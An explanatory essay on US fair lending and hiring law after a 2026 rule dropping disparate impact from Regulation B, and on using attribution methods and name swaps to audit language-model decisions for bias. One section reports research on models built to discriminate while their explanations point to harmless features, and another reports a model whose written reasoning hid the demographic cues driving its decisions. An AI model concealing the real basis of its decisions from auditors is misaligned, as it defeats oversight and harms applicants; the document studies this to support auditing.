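Until July 2026, a rejected borrower could sometimes claim discrimination without showing what the model had relied on. Under the effects test in Regulation B, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet as well by less harmful means. An applicant could start by comparing the approval rates of men and women.

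The CFPB published a rule removing the test on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. In the Federal Register, it relies mainly on the wording of ECOA, which has no phrase about an action's effects comparable to "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact in employment, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote the credit law.

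Under the new official comment, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. Several groups had warned the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The agency answered that applicants can still challenge proxies and pretexts as disparate treatment, and that liability for effects could burden AI developers and discourage models that expand access to credit. It declined to say whether statistical gaps between groups could be enough to prove disparate treatment, leaving that to the courts.

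The rule therefore makes evidence of what a model relied on more important in federal credit cases. If a bank's model lowers the scores of everyone whose job contract ends soon, the bank no longer violates Regulation B merely because more women than men hold such contracts. An applicant would have to show that the model responded to her sex, or that the bank deliberately used contracts as a stand-in for sex.

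It is unclear how the word "intention" applies to a language model. It is hard to argue that a bank has designed a proxy for sex if it rents a general-purpose model without knowing that the model treats applications mentioning women's associations less favorably. If the bank tests the model, sees the effect and keeps using it, the argument that it is applying a proxy becomes much stronger. That gives lenders a reason not to test their models. Regulation B partly offsets this by keeping the results of a privileged self-test from agencies and applicants, to encourage lenders to find and correct violations. It is uncertain whether running a model on invented applications would qualify as such a self-test.

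Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May. The Alliance argues that neither the statute nor the court decisions had changed. The groups did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, which expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Boston's federal district court on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

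Lenders can still face claims over disparate impact:

- Borrowers can argue in their own ECOA lawsuits that the CFPB has misread the Act. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that courts need not defer to the agency's reading.
- The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on homes. It does not protect people from age discrimination, and it would not help the invented applicant, who wants to pay off card debt.
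- States including New York and Illinois have their own fair lending laws, which courts and state agencies have read to cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule.

Sections 1981 and 1982 of the federal civil rights statutes also apply, but NCLC notes that they require proof of intentional discrimination. The CFPB's rule does not affect employment law, where Title VII itself provides for disparate impact claims. The age claim in *Mobley v. Workday* is also a disparate impact claim. But federal agencies are retreating from disparate impact enforcement. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the regulator of national banks has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair lending examinations.

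### When the file states the attribute

Attribution is most likely to detect reliance on a protected attribute when the file states the attribute, as in "a 32-year-old woman". The bank can calculate a score for "woman", then replace the word with "man" and compare the results.

Age is harder because it has no single opposite. Changing 60 to 30 may give quite different results from changing 60 to 50, and either change can make the rest of the file implausible. The law also permits some uses of age. Suppose a lender with a qualifying credit scoring system finds that age has the same attribution for two applicants, aged 24 and 66, adding 0.3 to each decision score. This may be lawful for the 24-year-old, but it is unlawful for the 66-year-old because of the special rule for applicants aged 62 or older.

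A stated attribute can also change a model's internal state without changing its answers much. Fuentes and Mueller (*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, 2026) tested this on three small open models. They compared the models' internal numbers for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for sentences by novices, and used the difference to measure a model's estimate of the user's competence. They then asked the models 2,000 professional questions, adding details such as "I'm a woman", and sampled five answers to each.

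Race and gender affected the internal measure but had little effect on the reading level of the answers. Gemma 2 2B, for example, rated white and Black users as more competent than Hispanic and Asian users. The measure could also influence decisions. When Fuentes and Mueller strengthened it in a separate hiring task, the same model's hiring rate rose from 49.6 to 74.6 per cent. Reversing it lowered the rate to 24.8 per cent.

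An attribution of the decision score would miss an internal difference that never affected the model's output. That is mostly the right result for a discrimination claim, because the law concerns how an employer treats applicants. But a small effect on the score can decide a close case, so an employer that checks only whether its model's answers change may miss a bias that would show up in the scores.

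### When a name or an association implies it

The invented loan file never mentions the applicant's sex, but it does mention a women's association. Suppose the bank tries four versions of that sentence:

| Version | Decision score |
|---|---|
| Volunteers for a women's association | 0.69 |
| No mention of volunteering | 0.59 |
| Volunteers for an association | 0.39 |
| Volunteers for a men's association | 0.09 |

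Replacing "women's" with "men's" in the sentence lowers the score by 0.6, while deleting the sentence lowers it by only 0.1. Deletion alone would suggest that the association hardly mattered, because it removes two effects that nearly cancel out. Volunteering counts in the applicant's favor and lowers the score by 0.2, but "women's" raises it by 0.3. A sex discrimination claim calls for a comparison with a similar man, whereas deletion compares the applicant with someone who didn't mention volunteering at all. The same sentence has a value of +0.2 in the earlier table because the comparison there was with an imaginary approved file.

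A high attribution can be just as misleading. Suppose instead that the model associates volunteering with having less time for paid work, and deleting the sentence lowers the score by 0.4. If replacing the women's association with a men's association leaves the score at 0.69, the model has treated the applicant as it would treat a man. The bank should still try several pairs, such as women's and men's choirs or football clubs, because the two associations in any one pair may differ in ways other than sex.

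Researchers often run the same kind of test with names. When Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini rate freelancers out of ten, the average effects of names were close to zero (+0.002 points for European women's names and +0.001 for Arabic men's names, neither statistically significant). But the effects of other facts depended on the name. A candidate with an Arabic name started 0.026 points lower than an otherwise identical candidate with a European man's name, but lost 0.071 points less for having too little experience. If he had no completed projects on the platform, he lost a further 0.068 points.

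An inexperienced candidate with an Arabic name could therefore score about 0.05 points higher, while an experienced one with no completed projects scored about 0.09 points lower. These differences are tiny compared with the ratings' standard deviation of 1.3, but they show how an average effect of zero can hide effects in both directions. Title VII protects individuals, so an employer can't excuse treating one candidate worse by treating another better. Attribution could miss such effects too. If the name changes how much experience counts, a method may assign part of the name's effect to the words about experience, which look like a legitimate reason.

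Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps. They gave models 111 real IT résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and included one of four warnings against bias in each prompt. With these prompts, the open models invited Black and white candidates to interviews at nearly the same rate. When the researchers added a company's name, location and culture, taken from Meta's public careers page, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

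When the models had to reason before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. All the gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. An employer could be liable for these as well, because Title VII protects white and male applicants on the same terms. The models are old by late 2026, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Still, a bias test or an attribution applies only to the prompt it used, so an employer should run both with the exact prompt it uses on real candidates.

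The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Because token attribution can attribute most of the decision to that reasoning, an employer might find no sign of race in either the reasoning or the attributions.

Name swaps also have a weakness, which *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) traces to the way models split words. "Emily" may be one token while "Emilee" is two. Nayeem and Rafiei checked nearly half a million first names against the vocabularies of 12 model families. Among common names with a clear demographic association, 64.8 per cent of white men's names were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 12.1 per cent of Black women's names. They then matched 200 single-token names with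 200 split names of the same race and gender and similar length and frequency. In a lending task, the models' internal associations with trustworthiness still differed systematically between the two sets.

A name swap may therefore measure the effect of splitting a name into several tokens as well as the effect of race. The difference matters legally because a model that rates people lower when their names are split would be using a neutral feature that disadvantages some groups more than others. That looks like disparate impact, which Regulation B no longer covers. An auditor could separate the two effects by comparing names with the same number of tokens. Token count can also distort attributions, since the small scores of a split name, like those of the loan number, can add up to a large total.

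### When many weak proxies carry it

A model can respond to someone's race or sex without seeing their name. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory.

A high attribution for "Howard" would not prove that race was the reason, because a college's name can also indicate prestige and location. To test the role of race more directly, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of examples to find the pattern inside the models that distinguished Black from white people, then set it to a neutral value. The preference for the historically Black colleges shrank sharply, which suggests that race accounted for much of it. This technique requires access to the model's weights.

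The problem gets worse when no single cue matters much. Suppose ten passages in a loan file, on subjects such as part-time work, a career break and a hobby, each add 0.06 to the score because they make the applicant seem more likely to be a woman. Together they add 0.6, as much as the association did in the swap, but none would rank high enough to appear in a refusal letter. If the cues are redundant, deleting one may not change the score.

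A swap test is also difficult here. Changing one passage moves the score by at most 0.06, so the bank would have to change all ten together. But a career break may be relevant to repayment for reasons unrelated to sex. Removing it would also change the applicant's work history, so there may be no realistic file that differs only in the applicant's sex.

Attribution is more useful across many applicants. If a method's contributions add up to each applicant's score minus that of a common reference input, the gap between the average scores of women and men splits exactly into gaps for each factor:

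$$\bar{S}_{\text{women}} - \bar{S}_{\text{men}} = \sum_k \big(\bar{A}_{k,\text{women}} - \bar{A}_{k,\text{men}}\big)$$

Here *S̄* is a group's average decision score and *Ā* is its average contribution from factor *k*. For an invented bank, the result might be:

| Factor | Average for women | Average for men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and hours | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| Career breaks | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
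| Income | −0.20 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Names and associations | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Late payments | +0.30 | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.73 | 0.33 | +0.40 |

The bank would learn that most of the gap comes from working patterns and career breaks, and could check whether these predict missed payments. The table would not show whether the model penalised career breaks because they are associated with women. It would be most useful under laws that still recognise disparate impact, where the bank would have to justify the factors that cause the gap.

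The calculation also requires knowing which applicants are women. Except for mortgages and in a few other cases, Regulation B bars lenders from asking applicants their race or sex, so lenders that want to check for gaps often estimate these from names and addresses. Commenters on the 2026 rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep doing this, but the agency declined to add guidance.

### Can attributions find a known bias?

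Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether attributions identify biased predictions. Their models classified online comments as hateful or not. For each comment that mentioned a group, they replaced the identifying words with those for other groups and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer changed:

$$\text{unfairness}(x) = \left| f(x) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g'} f\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

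Here *f* is the probability of the original answer, and the sum runs over the *m* versions that mention another group. For each of 16 variants of attribution methods, they then took the largest attribution on any identifying word, ignoring its sign, and checked whether it was higher for comments with more unfairness.

The best methods did well. Deleting the identifying word worked best on BERT, an older type of language model, while certain gradient methods worked best on the newer Qwen3-4B. Methods that averaged a token's many numbers did much worse than methods that used their overall size, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a token's contributions are +0.5, −0.2 and +0.1, their average is 0.13 and their overall size is 0.55.

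Overall size is never negative, so, like FlashTrace's scores, it can't show whether "women's" helped or hurt the applicant. Discrimination claims and refusal letters both need that information. Wang and colleagues also found that a method's faithfulness did not determine how well it detected bias, so a bank can't assume that the method it chose for refusal letters will also detect discrimination well.

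Attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairer of several models, and the fairness measures themselves can conflict. Training BERT on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped taught it to ignore the swapped words and reduced its average unfairness on race from 3.17 to 0.50. But the gap between racial groups in wrongly flagged comments grew from 0.50 to 5.88, and the gap in missed hate speech grew from 10.04 to 18.45. Similarly, a lender's model could pass every name swap and still approve groups at different rates.

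The study offers only indirect evidence about lending. It uses hate speech datasets, which contain explicit words for race, gender and religion, and this is the easiest of the three situations. Its main results also exclude models that reason before they answer.

Attribution methods can also wrongly indicate that a model relies on race, sex or age. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that some methods favour certain words or positions regardless of what the model is doing. On one recent type of text classifier, a basic gradient method strongly favoured the first token of the input. In a résumé, that is usually part of the candidate's name. An employer could check for this by moving the name to the end of the résumé and recalculating the attributions.

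### Explanations that hide discrimination

A lender could also build a model to pass inspection. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a classifier could discriminate on real cases while its LIME and SHAP explanations pointed to harmless features. They exploited both methods' reliance on artificial inputs, which can look quite unlike real applications. In the same year, Pruthi and colleagues trained language models to use protected words while giving them little weight in attention, a popular kind of explanation.

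Wang and colleagues later found that attributions still detected biased predictions in models whose developers had trained them to rely less on protected words. Those developers were trying to reduce bias, so the result does not show that attributions would detect deliberate concealment.

An auditor facing a dishonest lender should therefore choose the test files independently and make them look like ordinary applications, with realistic names and histories. A model can't easily behave well only on the test files if nothing distinguishes them from real applications. Any concealment the auditor uncovered would be strong evidence of the "intention" that the new comment requires.

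### What attribution adds to a swap test

Wang and colleagues judged attributions by whether they agreed with the results of swapping groups. The swap was the standard because it comes closer to the legal question of whether this applicant would have fared better as a man, or as a white or younger person. A bank that can run the swap gains little from an attribution for the swapped word, and it should not treat a low attribution as proof that its model ignored race, sex or age.

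However, a swap can only test wording that somebody already suspects. An auditor will think of testing names, but may not think of a choir, a college or a phrase about returning to work. A single calculation can produce gradient attributions for every word in a file, so a bank could run them on thousands of refused applications and look for words that repeatedly raise the score and appear mostly in women's files. "Women's association" might be among them. The bank would then swap in a men's association and, in the invented example, find the difference of 0.6 that deleting the sentence did not show.

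## How stable are attributions, and would they hold up as evidence?

A bank that relies on an attribution may have to defend it in court years later. The other side's expert will repeat the calculation, perhaps with different software, and may get different reasons. An explanation is stable to the extent that it stays the same when nothing that should affect it has changed. A stable explanation can still be inaccurate, since a method could attribute every decision to the first word of the file. But if the reasons for a refusal change while the applicant's facts stay the same, a court will want the bank to explain the difference.

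More computing power can remove some of these changes. Others come from choices that somebody at the bank made and would have to defend.

### Random samples and rounding

Some attribution methods use random sampling. LIME fits its formula to randomly altered files, and Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, calculates slopes at random points, as *Noiser* (2025) describes. Leave-one-out and ordinary integrated gradients use no random sampling.

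Sampling noise is easy to estimate. In the earlier loan example, the late payment added 1.5 to the score if it came before the job contract and 2.5 if it came after, which gave it a Shapley value of 2. Software that samples 25 random orders estimates that value with a standard error of 0.1. With 100 orders, the standard error is 0.05, because halving the error takes four times as many orders.

That takes a lot of computation with a language model. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) used a more efficient version of SHAP, which runs each sampled order forwards and then backwards, because every calculation needed answers from the model. In the loan example, one pair of runs gives 1.5 and 2.5, and their average, 2, is the exact value. Some noise remains if three or more facts interact.

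A bank can also fix the seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, but every run then repeats the same result with the same error. Trying several seeds and reporting the spread is more informative. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) did this for a method that learns which internal components of a model matter. Over three seeds, its average quality score across 12 combinations of task and model was 2.03, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. But when a Llama model answered hard science questions, the main seed scored 2.99, while the average of the three was 2.50. A lender's attributions could likewise be stable on average but unstable for individual applicants, and the lender owes every applicant accurate reasons.

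Rounding is another source of noise. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open Qwen3 model 1,000 times, with settings that always chose the most likely token, and got 80 different replies. When he changed the software so that other requests no longer affected the order of calculation, all 1,000 replies were identical.

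Those figures are for text, not attributions. If a model answers "deny" straight away, rounding should normally change its decision score only slightly. Rounding is a greater risk if the model reasons first, because one different word early on can lead to different reasoning, and the attribution will then describe a different text. A bank can avoid this by saving the original reasoning and running the attribution on that text.

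### The reference input and the method

The choice of reference input can also change the reasons, and the bank has to justify that choice. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options for RoBERTa, an older language model: embeddings of zeros, a mask token, a padding token, or the average of all the model's embeddings. It warns that attributions are reliable only if the choice is appropriate. No option is obviously appropriate for the models behind chatbots. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that these models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

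*FRInGe* (2026) describes methods that average over many references. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single reference, but somebody still has to choose the set. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the leading reason often depended on which 50 successful applicants they used as references. Using 500 would not have settled whether to choose them at random or for their similarity to the refused applicant.

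Different methods also disagree with each other. Krishna and colleagues named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, the study compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Krishna and colleagues also interviewed data scientists, most of whom had encountered such disagreements and had no principled way to resolve them.

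*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found somewhat better agreement among its three methods, but it compared only the sizes of the scores. Two methods could therefore agree perfectly even if they differed on whether a feature pushed towards an answer or away from it. The weights of a simple classifier, the closest thing in the study to scorecard coefficients, matched none of the three.

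Sarpong and Commey argue that many of these disagreements are unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and group the input in the same way, then comparing what each treats as a missing fact. If two methods still disagree after a bank has matched these settings, one may be faulty or need more samples. If the settings differ, averaging the two results would produce a number that measures neither quantity.

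### Rewording the same facts

Loan officers may word a fact such as "One card payment was 45 days late in October" differently, and these differences often affect a model's output when they should not. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score its progress on a written instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when researchers asked each model the same thing ten times, and 0.52 when they reworded the instruction. The variance from rewording was therefore about 33 times the variance from repetition. These were the models' own scores, not attributions, but an attribution of such a score would have to explain a different number for each wording.

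*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) provides some direct evidence on attribution. It trained a classifier to find the parts of a conversation that led a model to give an unsafe answer. The classifier was scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of correct items that are flagged. Rewording the user's messages reduced the F1 score for finding the right message from 61.9 to 46.9, but the score for finding the right words fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. The method was neither a gradient nor a perturbation method, so a lender using one of those could see larger or smaller changes.

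A bank could measure the effect itself by adapting a formula from *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026), which rewords a prompt *k* times and finds the share of versions that get the most common answer:

$$PC@k = \frac{\text{number of versions with the most common answer}}{k}$$

If eight of ten rewordings lead to a refusal, the decision scores 0.8. The bank could score the reasons in the same way. If all ten rewordings lead to a refusal but only six give the same three main reasons, the decision scores 1 and the reasons score 0.6.

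A low score would not prove that the attribution method is faulty, because the model may rely on different facts when the wording changes, and a good attribution should then change as well. On Azime and colleagues' German loan data, for example, the models' accuracy varied considerably with the wording of the instructions. The bank can check for this by editing the same fact in two versions of the file. If correcting the late payment lowers the decision score by 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other, the model itself is unstable.

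Averaging the attributions over many rewordings would give steadier reasons, but those reasons would explain a typical version of the file. Regulation B requires the factors the lender actually considered. The bank should therefore compute attributions for the text it used, and use the variation across rewordings to judge how far to trust the result.

### A new version of the model

A vendor's update can change both the decisions and the reasons for them. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) ranked words by how sensitive each of seven models was to them, then compared the rankings. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. Updates to a single product may change the rankings less.

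Azime and colleagues give an example closer to a model update. They calculated attributions for Google's Gemma 2 9B and for a version trained further to follow instructions, and described the two sets as completely different on one Ghanaian loan file. This single example suggests that a bank should not explain last year's refusal with this year's version of the model, even if both versions refuse the applicant.

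### When two reasons change places

Small changes in the scores can alter a notice. Suppose a bank gives three reasons and calculates the attributions for one refused applicant twice, with different random samples:

| Factor | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Late card payment | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Job contract ends soon | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Short credit history | **0.31** | 0.28 |
| High card balance | 0.27 | **0.30** |

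No score moved by more than 0.03, but the third reason changed from credit history to card balance. Common statistics can make this change look harmless. If the file had ten factors and only these two swapped places, the rank correlation between the two runs would be 0.99.

Suppose the first run gave the true values, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.03. The third and fourth factors would then swap in about one run in six. The bank could reduce that to one run in a hundred by taking about six times as many samples. It could also give all four reasons, since their order does not matter under ECOA.

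More samples would not reconcile the two runs if they had used different reference applicants. The bank would then have two precise but different answers, and would need to be able to explain to a court why it preferred one.

### An attribution before a federal judge

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The side that calls the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony:

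- will help the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- applies those methods reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions judges can ask about a method. They include whether anyone has tested it, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use and whether the relevant experts generally accept it. The list is flexible, and a method need not pass every test.

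The attribution has to be reliable, but an expert could give reliable evidence of why a bank's model refused someone even if the model predicts credit risk badly. For example, the expert might testify that the late payment and the job contract were the main reasons for a refusal, and that the women's association was not one of them.

The expert's testimony is easy to test if it predicts what the model will do. The expert can remove the two stated facts, swap the women's association for a men's one and report the decision scores. Testimony that says only that the late payment "contributed 0.8" is harder to test, because that number depends on the reference file and on how the method divides joint effects.

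**Error rate.** No single error rate covers all uses of an attribution method, so the bank would have to measure one on its own model. It could add a known refusal rule to the prompt, as in the earlier test. If the method missed the rule in 10 of 200 files, the error rate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9 per cent. The bank should not present that figure as the error rate for ordinary refusals. Getting the same answer twice does not establish a low error rate either.

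There is no agreed standard for choosing the reference, the groups of tokens or the number of samples. Sarpong and Commey's checklist lists the choices researchers should report but doesn't recommend particular ones. A bank that follows a written procedure for every refusal is in a better position than one whose expert picks the settings for trial.

**Peer review and acceptance.** Researchers have published a great deal on attribution, including proofs that popular methods cannot answer some of the questions people use them for. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, write that SHAP is widely adopted for credit risk models but that its stability across model runs has received little attention. Wide use on tabular data does not show that attribution is accepted for text. This could be a bigger obstacle in states such as New York and Illinois, where courts focus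 on general acceptance.

An expert has a reasonable chance of getting a narrow claim admitted in federal court if they confirm it by editing the file. The claim that an attribution lists a model's true reasons in order is much weaker, because measures of faithfulness conflict. Even if the judge admits the testimony, the other side can cross-examine the expert and present its own attribution.

To do that, an applicant's expert needs access to the model or a record of its outputs. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*, an update on practice in one Virginia federal court, advises lawyers to raise AI discovery issues early and address them in protective orders, which can keep trade secrets confidential.

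No well-known American ruling addresses whether a token attribution is admissible, so these are predictions from the general rules. The published rulings in *Mobley v. Workday* discussed earlier do not decide this either. The European disputes over Dun & Bradstreet's and SCHUFA's scores came closer, because they concerned the influence of individual factors, but nobody in either dispute demanded the output of a particular attribution method.

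### Evidence from software without an expert

A bank might instead ask a compliance officer to read out the reasons on the screen. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which advises the federal judiciary, sees a possible gap here. An expert who relies on AI must satisfy Rule 702, but the rule does not clearly apply if an ordinary witness presents the AI's output.

The committee drafted Rule 707 to close the gap. The version released for public comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Many commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

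Proposed Rule 707 is not law and may never become law. In May 2026, the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and added a duty to notify the other side. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. But the committee decided not to publish it for comment and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

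Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, instead proposes extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people told them. The committee thought hearsay law probably did not apply, because nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Under Bellin's approach, the compliance officer could repeat the software's reasons only if a hearsay exception allowed it.

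In its explanatory note, the committee asks whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators can get access to it, what records it keeps and whether others can reproduce its output. The note has no legal force, but judges could ask similar questions under Rule 702. The committee suggests that courts should usually reject a process that nobody can explain, unless validation studies show a low error rate. It also expects opponents to attack AI evidence by pointing out earlier inconsistencies. They could, for example, point to a second attribution that gives different reasons.

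### An employer that changes its explanation

An employer's inconsistency can also be evidence of discrimination. In many job discrimination cases, courts use the three steps from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The applicant makes an initial case, the employer gives a lawful reason for the rejection, and the applicant then tries to show that this reason is a pretext, a false reason that hides the real one. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury may, but need not, infer discrimination from an initial case together with evidence that the employer's explanation is false.

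Applicants often look for explanations that have changed. In *EEOC v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (2001), the Fourth Circuit treated the fact that an employer had given different justifications at different times as in itself evidence of pretext. But in *Johnson v. Nordstrom* (2001), the Seventh Circuit found no inconsistency where an employer had supplemented its original reasons.

Suppose an employer tells a candidate that its model rejected her because of a gap between jobs. After she sues, the employer runs a different attribution method and says the reason was her lack of a certificate. This looks like a changed explanation, and the switch in methods would be a weak defense unless the employer could show what was wrong with the first one. If both methods had ranked the gap and the missing certificate among the top three reasons, and only their order had changed, the employer could more plausibly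 say it had added detail.

If the candidate's own expert produces the second attribution, the employer has not changed its explanation, so the conflict between the two attributions is not evidence of shifting reasons. It may still help her show that the stated reason was false, especially if filling the gap in her employment history leaves the model's score unchanged.

The employer will probably argue that it honestly believed its software's output. Courts often accept an honest mistake as a defence to a claim of pretext, because the issue is whether the employer lied about its motive. That defence is weaker if the employer had seen conflicting attributions and mentioned only the convenient one. It is unclear how the defence applies when a model made the decision and no person held any belief about the candidate at the time.

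Some courts use the same three steps in credit cases, but in *Latimore v. Citibank* (1998), the Seventh Circuit refused to apply them directly to lending. A lender whose reasons change has a more immediate problem under ECOA, because the applicant can argue, without proving discrimination, that the original notice was inaccurate.

### The company that picks its own explanation

The company that chooses the attribution method usually has an interest in the result. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2022) centres on this problem. It contrasts a developer who wants to find and fix a model's faults with a company that is explaining a refusal to someone who may sue, and would prefer an explanation that nobody can contest.

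They argue that a complex model has no single correct explanation to check the company's against. The explanation depends on the method and its settings, which the company controls, and the applicant sees only the one the company chose. An outside examiner could check whether the company's explanations are consistent with one another. But an examiner with full access to the model could test it for discrimination directly, and would have little need for the explanations.

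With five methods, four reference inputs and three ways to group the tokens, a bank can produce 60 attributions for one refusal and choose which one to report. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of leaving an embarrassing fact out of the main reasons, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one did so. Real attributions are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a bank that tried all 60 would still be very likely to find one that omitted the fact.

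Shanklin and colleagues found conflicts between measures of faithfulness, so the bank could also pick its attribution first and then find a measure that favours it.

A bank can answer much of this objection by fixing its attribution procedure before it decides any applications. It can write down the method, the reference input, the groups, the number of samples and the tests it will use, and deposit a dated copy with its regulator or an outside auditor. If it then applies the same procedure to every refusal and keeps every result, a later switch of method would show in the records.

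A fixed procedure prevents the bank from picking the explanation it prefers for one applicant's refusal, but the bank could still try all 60 combinations on old applications and adopt the one that most often hides an awkward fact. An auditor could reduce that risk by choosing the procedure or by requiring the bank to disclose the alternatives it tried. The procedure can also be inaccurate. Bordt and colleagues argue persuasively that an applicant should not have to trust a lender's attribution on its own, but their argument is much weaker against an attribution whose main claims an outsider can check by changing the file.

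### What to keep

The Houston school district rated its teachers with a private company's secret software. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers pursue a due process claim because they had no real way to verify their scores. They could bring this constitutional claim because their employer was public, but a private lender that could not reproduce its reasons for a decision would also find it hard to defend those reasons.

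To reproduce an attribution, a bank needs to keep:

- the complete prompt, with the applicant's file and the bank's instructions;
- the exact model version, its settings and the way it split the text into tokens;
- the answer, any reasoning that the model wrote, the decision score and the threshold;
- the reference input and the list of token groups;
- the version of the attribution software, with its settings and random seed;
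- the raw scores, as well as the reasons that the bank took from them.

Different hardware can still change the last digits. The bank should therefore state in advance how closely a second calculation must match the first, for example within 0.01 for every factor.

The model is the hardest part to keep. A bank that runs an open-weight model can store a copy of the weights, but one that rents its model depends on the vendor. Nobody can recalculate the slopes for integrated gradients without the weights, whereas perturbation results can be recalculated from saved scores. For a file with five passages, the bank can save all 32 combinations and their decision scores. Years later, another expert could use them to check the leave-one-out results, the Shapley values or a fitted formula without running the model. The scores would not show the effect of a change the bank never tried, such as replacing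 the women's association with a men's one, so the bank should save the results of such swaps too.

The law sets minimum periods for keeping records, but they vary widely:

| Rule | Who it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Lenders, for consumer applications | 25 months after notice of the decision |
| Regulation B | Lenders, for most small-business applications | 12 months after notice of the decision |
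| Federal rules under Title VII | Private employers | One year after the record or the decision, whichever is later |
| Colorado's 2026 statute | Employers and lenders with covered systems | Three years after the decision |
| California's civil rights rules | Employers | Four years |
| EU AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | Users of high-risk systems, for automatic logs | Six months |

Regulation B requires lenders to keep the application, the recorded information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons. That clearly includes the prompt. It might not include an attribution calculated after the decision, although the attribution would be the main support for the reasons in the letter. Applicants have five years to sue under ECOA, so a bank that deletes its records after 25 months could face a claim almost three years later with no record of how it chose those reasons. Once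 a lender or employer knows of a charge, an investigation or a likely lawsuit, it generally has to keep the relevant records until the matter ends.

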